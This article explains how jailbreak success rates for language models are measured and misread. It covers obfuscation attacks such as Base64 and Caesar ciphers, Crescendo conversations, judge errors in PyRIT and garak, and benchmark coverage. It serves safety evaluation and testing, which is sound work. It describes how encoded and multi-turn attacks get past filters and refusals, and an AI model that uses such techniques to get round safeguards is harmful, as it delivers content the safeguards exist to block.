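All three systems have a true success rate of 5%. System A relies on its filter, and nobody knows what its main model would have done with the 80 blocked requests. System C relies on its model's inability to read the cipher, so its success rate may rise when the developer installs a more capable model. The last column counts every confused reply as a success, which makes C look by far the least safe. That column also assumes that the judge treats a block as a refusal.

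Fox (2025), in *Red-teaming a RAG app with the Azure AI Evaluation SDK*, gives a real example of a rate that merges two outcomes. She tested a shopping assistant with several models, and the GPT-4o mini version had an attack success rate of 0%. A content filter blocked many of the attacks, and Fox credits the model's safety training for stopping the rest. She expected the model to score 0% without the filter too but didn't test this, so the contribution of each safeguard is unknown.

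The judge's mistakes can be larger than the effect under study. Song (2026) explains in *Scoring Scorers* that PyRIT's earliest scorers searched for text such as "Sorry". Its developers later turned to language models as judges. The refusal judge in Microsoft's Foundry example has a published accuracy of 87.85%, and its published precision and recall imply that it misses about 12% of refusals. If that rate held in a new test, a model that refused every request would appear to fail about 12% of the time.

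An error that affects all attacks equally would at least leave their ranking unchanged. But Chouldechova and colleagues point out that judges can make more errors on some jailbreak methods than on others. If *s* is the true success rate, *c* the share of real successes that the judge catches and *w* the share of failures that it wrongly accepts, then on average

measured rate = *cs* + *w*(1 − *s*)

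Suppose plain and encoded requests both truly succeed 10% of the time, and the judge catches 90% of the successes in both cases. It wrongly accepts 2% of the failures on plain requests but 15% on encoded ones, because garbled replies confuse it. The measured rates are 10.8% and 22.5%, so encoding seems to double the attack's success when it has no effect at all. A tester who has measured *c* and *w* for each method can recover the true rate:

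*s* = (measured rate − *w*) / (*c* − *w*)

Changing the judge can reverse a comparison between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite an earlier study in which a rule-based judge scored a jailbreak as successful on 24% of requests to Claude Haiku and 40% of those to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With ChatGPT as the judge, the rates were 64% and 36%.

### A test that measures decoding

PyRIT includes an encoding scenario modelled on garak's encoding probe. Microsoft's *Garak Scenarios* describes it as a test of whether a model will decode and comply with encoded harmful prompts. The scenario encodes text, asks the model to decode it, and checks whether the decoded text appears in the reply. By default, the encoded texts are slurs and fragments of malicious web code.

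Microsoft's *pyrit.score.DecodingScorer* describes the check as text matching between the request and the reply. Suppose the hidden text is the harmless instruction "Write a haiku about rain", and the check looks for those words anywhere in the reply:

| Reply | Result of the check | What the model did |
|---|---|---|
| "The text says: Write a haiku about rain." | Success | Decoded the instruction without following it |
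| "It says 'Write a haiku about rain', but I can't help with that." | Success | Decoded the instruction and refused |
| A haiku about rain | Failure | Decoded the instruction and complied |
| "The text seems to be about trains." | Failure | Misread the instruction |

As a measure of compliance, the check scores the two most important cases backwards. It makes more sense for the default texts, because a model that repeats a slur has already produced something its developer may not want, whereas repeating a request for dangerous instructions gives the attacker nothing new.

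In Microsoft's sample run, GPT-4o "succeeded" in 18 of 20 Base64 tests (90%) and in the single test without an encoding (100%). This shows that GPT-4o could usually decode the Base64 text and that nothing stopped it from repeating the result. It isn't evidence of a 90% jailbreak rate. Because the baseline is only one attempt, it also doesn't show that Base64 made the model ten points safer.

Failed attacks are just as ambiguous. According to NVIDIA's documentation for garak, a model passes one of the tool's decoding checks if its response does not decode the payload. A blocked request, a refusal and a misreading can all count as a pass.

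A decoding test is useful alongside a jailbreak test. If a model correctly decodes 95% of harmless sentences written in a Caesar cipher, misreading probably doesn't explain most of its failures to answer forbidden requests in that cipher.

### Finding what the obfuscation adds

To find out what a cipher contributes to a conversation, a tester has to run neither technique, each one alone, and both together. These invented results come from 100 attempts in each condition:

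| Condition | Blocked | Refused | Misread | Complied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain request, one message | 70 | 26 | 0 | 4 |
| Caesar cipher, one message | 30 | 44 | 20 | 6 |
| Crescendo, plain text | 20 | 38 | 2 | 40 |
| Crescendo with Caesar cipher | 8 | 22 | 40 | 30 |

Adding the cipher to a single message produces two more successes per 100, but adding it to the conversation produces ten fewer. In the conversation, the cipher reduces blocks and refusals, but the model misreads 40 conversations instead of 2, which probably explains the drop. The combination might succeed more often than Crescendo alone against a model that read the cipher better.

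A tester who ran only the first and last conditions would see success rise from 4% to 30% and might credit the cipher with part of the increase. Goel and colleagues' headline measure, the Resilience Gap, makes this kind of comparison. It is the share of safe responses without an attack minus the share under attack, with both scored by the same evaluator. Here it would be 96% − 70%, or 26 points. That is a reasonable summary of the whole attack's effect, but it doesn't show how much each technique contributed.

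One hundred attempts per condition are also too few to establish either effect. Assuming independent attempts, the approximate 95% interval for the cipher's effect is −4 to +8 points in a single message and −23 to +3 points in the conversation. For an 80% chance of detecting a true change, a tester would need about 350 attempts per condition for a drop from 40% to 30%, and about 1,850 per condition for a rise from 4% to 6%.

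Using the same objectives in all four conditions makes the comparison more precise, because differences in difficulty affect each condition equally. The target version and the judge also have to stay the same. Single messages are harder to compare with conversations, because a conversation can give the attacker eight tries. Eight independent plain requests with a 4% chance each would succeed at least once 28% of the time, so much of Crescendo's advantage in this example could come from repetition. The comparison between plain and enciphered text doesn't have this problem as long as both conversations have the same limits.

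Bugnot and colleagues came close to this design when they compared pairs of techniques with each technique alone. They counted a reply as a success only if it was unsafe and met the original intent, which excludes misreadings. They assumed that the models would reliably block the plain requests. They also calculated each pair's success rate only on prompts where both changes had survived, but each single technique's rate on all 520. If the surviving prompts were easier than average, the pair would look more effective than it was. Calculating all the rates on the same requests would avoid this.

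Records of what attackers chose to do are weaker evidence than an experiment. The most effective pair of techniques that Giarrusso and colleagues identify succeeded in 6 of 20 conversations (30%). But combined attacks that included one of the two, prefix injection, which tells the model how to begin its answer, succeeded 31.1% of the time, so the pair's rate doesn't show that the second technique added anything. One task in their study also had a 48% success rate and skewed the overall results, so a technique could look effective because people used it on that task.

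### How the list of attacks changes the score

The Foundry scenario in PyRIT offers 25 strategies. About 18 of them are text transforms, such as Base64, Morse code and look-alike letters. The rest are a ready-made jailbreak prompt, an added suffix, a change of tense, Crescendo and three more automated attacks.

Suppose that each of the 18 transforms succeeds 2% of the time against some model and each of the other seven strategies succeeds 40% of the time. If a tester runs all 25 equally often, the average is

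(18 × 2% + 7 × 40%) / 25 = 12.6%

If the tester first averages each group and then gives the groups equal weight, the result is

(2% + 40%) / 2 = 21%

The model is the same in both cases. If the tool's developers added ten more ciphers that also succeeded 2% of the time, the first figure would fall to 9.6% and the second would stay at 21%. Adding ciphers to a flat list can therefore improve a model's score without any change to the model.

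Equal weights for the two groups are arbitrary. A determined attacker who can choose a strategy will use whatever works, so 40% may be the most relevant figure for them. Someone who copies encodings from a website may succeed 2% of the time. The best solution is to publish the success rate and number of attempts for each strategy, along with any average, so that readers can apply their own weights.

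### How little a small test can show

Fox's article also shows how easily a small test can suggest a ranking. She ran 56 attacks on the shopping assistant with Hermes 3, a small model that its developers describe as neutrally aligned. The intervals below are 95% Wilson intervals, which give a range of true success rates reasonably compatible with the result. They work better for small samples than the usual "plus or minus" calculation.

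| Level | Type of attack | Successes | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Simple text changes, such as Morse code or URL encoding | 2 of 24 | 8.3% | 2–26% |
| Moderate | Rewording the question as if about a hypothetical past | 2 of 16 | 12.5% | 3–36% |
| Difficult | The same rewording with URL encoding | 3 of 16 | 18.8% | 7–43% |

For *k* successes in *n* attempts, with *p* = *k*/*n* and *z* = 1.96, the interval is

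[*p* + *z*²/(2*n*) ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/(4*n*²))] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

The rates rise with each level, but the data don't establish that the true rates follow that order. Intervals can overlap even when the difference is real, so a direct comparison of the groups is better. If the five successes in the easy and difficult groups had been distributed at random among their 40 attempts, the difficult group would have had three or more about 31% of the time. This calculation assumes that attempts are independent, but results from several versions of the same question may be more alike than independent results would be.

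The moderate and difficult rows come closest to showing what an encoding adds, because they differ by URL encoding, which replaces spaces and some symbols with codes (`Say hello` becomes `Say%20hello`). The difficult row has 3 successes out of 16 and the moderate row has 2, but at least one of the difficult successes is doubtful. In Fox's example, the user asked about making a weapon, and the model recommended a GPS navigator while saying the device was unsuitable for that purpose. The judge counted this as a success because the model was trying to answer. A stricter judge who rejected only this response would score both rows 2 of 16.

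### Agreement between labellers

Two people who read the same log may record different techniques, and percentage agreement can hide this when a technique is rare. Suppose two labellers check 100 conversations for obfuscation. Both find it in 7, neither finds it in 87, and each finds it in 3 where the other doesn't. They agree on 94% of the conversations, but on only 7 of the 13 in which at least one of them found obfuscation.

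Cohen's kappa corrects for the agreement expected by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Each labeller in the example marks 10% of the conversations, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82%. Kappa is (0.94 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.67, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. For records with several labels, it makes sense to report kappa for each technique and check separately whether the labellers agree on the order of the techniques.

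*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) reports how consistently attacks on language models were classified under a taxonomy. People labelled 115 attacks twice. They agreed on the broad category 86.1% of the time, and kappa was 0.70 for the most specific categories. A second language model reclassified 200 attacks and matched the original label for the attacker's target in 94.5% of cases, but matched both the target and the technique in only 80.5%. So the technique, which matters most for classifying obfuscation, seems harder to agree on than the target. These attacks were described in research papers, and real conversations that mix techniques could well be harder to label.

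### Tools that change between tests

The same label can refer to different tests in different years. In Fox's article from August 2025, a difficult attack combined an easy change with a moderate one. In Microsoft's later Foundry documentation, the four difficult strategies are Crescendo and three other automated attacks. A graph of success rates for "difficult" attacks from both sources would compare a URL-encoded question with a whole conversation.

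PyRIT's encoding scenario changed less visibly. According to Microsoft's documentation, an earlier version had no option for a baseline without encoding, while a later one includes the baseline by default. The sample report counts the baseline in its overall success rate. If a test sends equal numbers of plain and encoded requests, and 4% of the plain ones and 6% of the encoded ones succeed, adding the baseline alone lowers the overall rate from 6% to 5%.

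Garak has a newer kind of encoding probe that checks whether the model acts on the decoded text. This kind appears in NVIDIA's recent documentation but not in a stable edition, so a result labelled only "garak, Base64" could come from the older or the newer kind.

A record should include the versions of both the tool and the target. Microsoft's sample reports print a version number, 0.12.1.dev0, but "dev" marks a development version, which can change without a new release number, so recording the exact code revision is safer. If the tool changes during a long project, testers can run the old and new versions once on the same model to see how much of any later change in the score comes from the tool.

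### What a claim of coverage counts

A benchmark may be said to cover obfuscation when it tests only a small part of it. Iyer and colleagues examined such claims using a taxonomy of 507 kinds of attack, most of them drawn from 932 papers. They arranged these in a grid with four rows for the attacker's target and six columns for the type of defence the technique gets around. Then they checked three major benchmarks to see which of the 24 cells were tested.

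HarmBench covers four cells, all of which involve getting a model to produce harmful output. InjecAgent and AgentDojo, which test AI agents against instructions hidden in outside data, cover two more. Together, the three benchmarks cover at most 6 of the 24 cells, or 25%. Adding three more benchmarks didn't cover any new cells.

If each of the 507 kinds of attack counts equally, coverage rises to about 80%, because the benchmarks test the cells that researchers have studied most. Iyer and colleagues prefer the 25% figure, since a threat can be serious even if few papers describe it. That is a fair reason not to rely on the 80%, but the 25% figure gives every cell equal weight, which is no better justified. One of the six covered cells, hidden instructions that extract information, contains no attacks in their taxonomy, although two benchmarks test for it.

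Obfuscation has 132 entries, more than any other column, and 125 of them concern harmful output. The audit counts a cell as fully covered if a benchmark tests at least five methods from it or has a dedicated set of tests. A benchmark could therefore leave out well over 100 kinds of obfuscation and still get full credit.

It could also get credit without encoding anything, because the audit classifies GCG as obfuscation. GCG is an automated method that searches for a string of characters that makes a model more likely to comply when added to a request. The request can remain in plain English, so a good result against GCG is little evidence of how a model handles Base64. Iyer and colleagues found GCG under 29 different names in 376 papers, so records also need stable identifiers.

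The grid is even less informative about combinations because it gives each attack one target and one technique, and the taxonomy has a single entry for hybrid and composite jailbreaks. Crescendo belongs under persuasion and a Caesar cipher under obfuscation, so a benchmark could cover both columns without testing an attack that combines them. Anyone who claims to cover obfuscation should list the transforms tested, the number of attempts for each, and, separately, the combinations in which they appeared.
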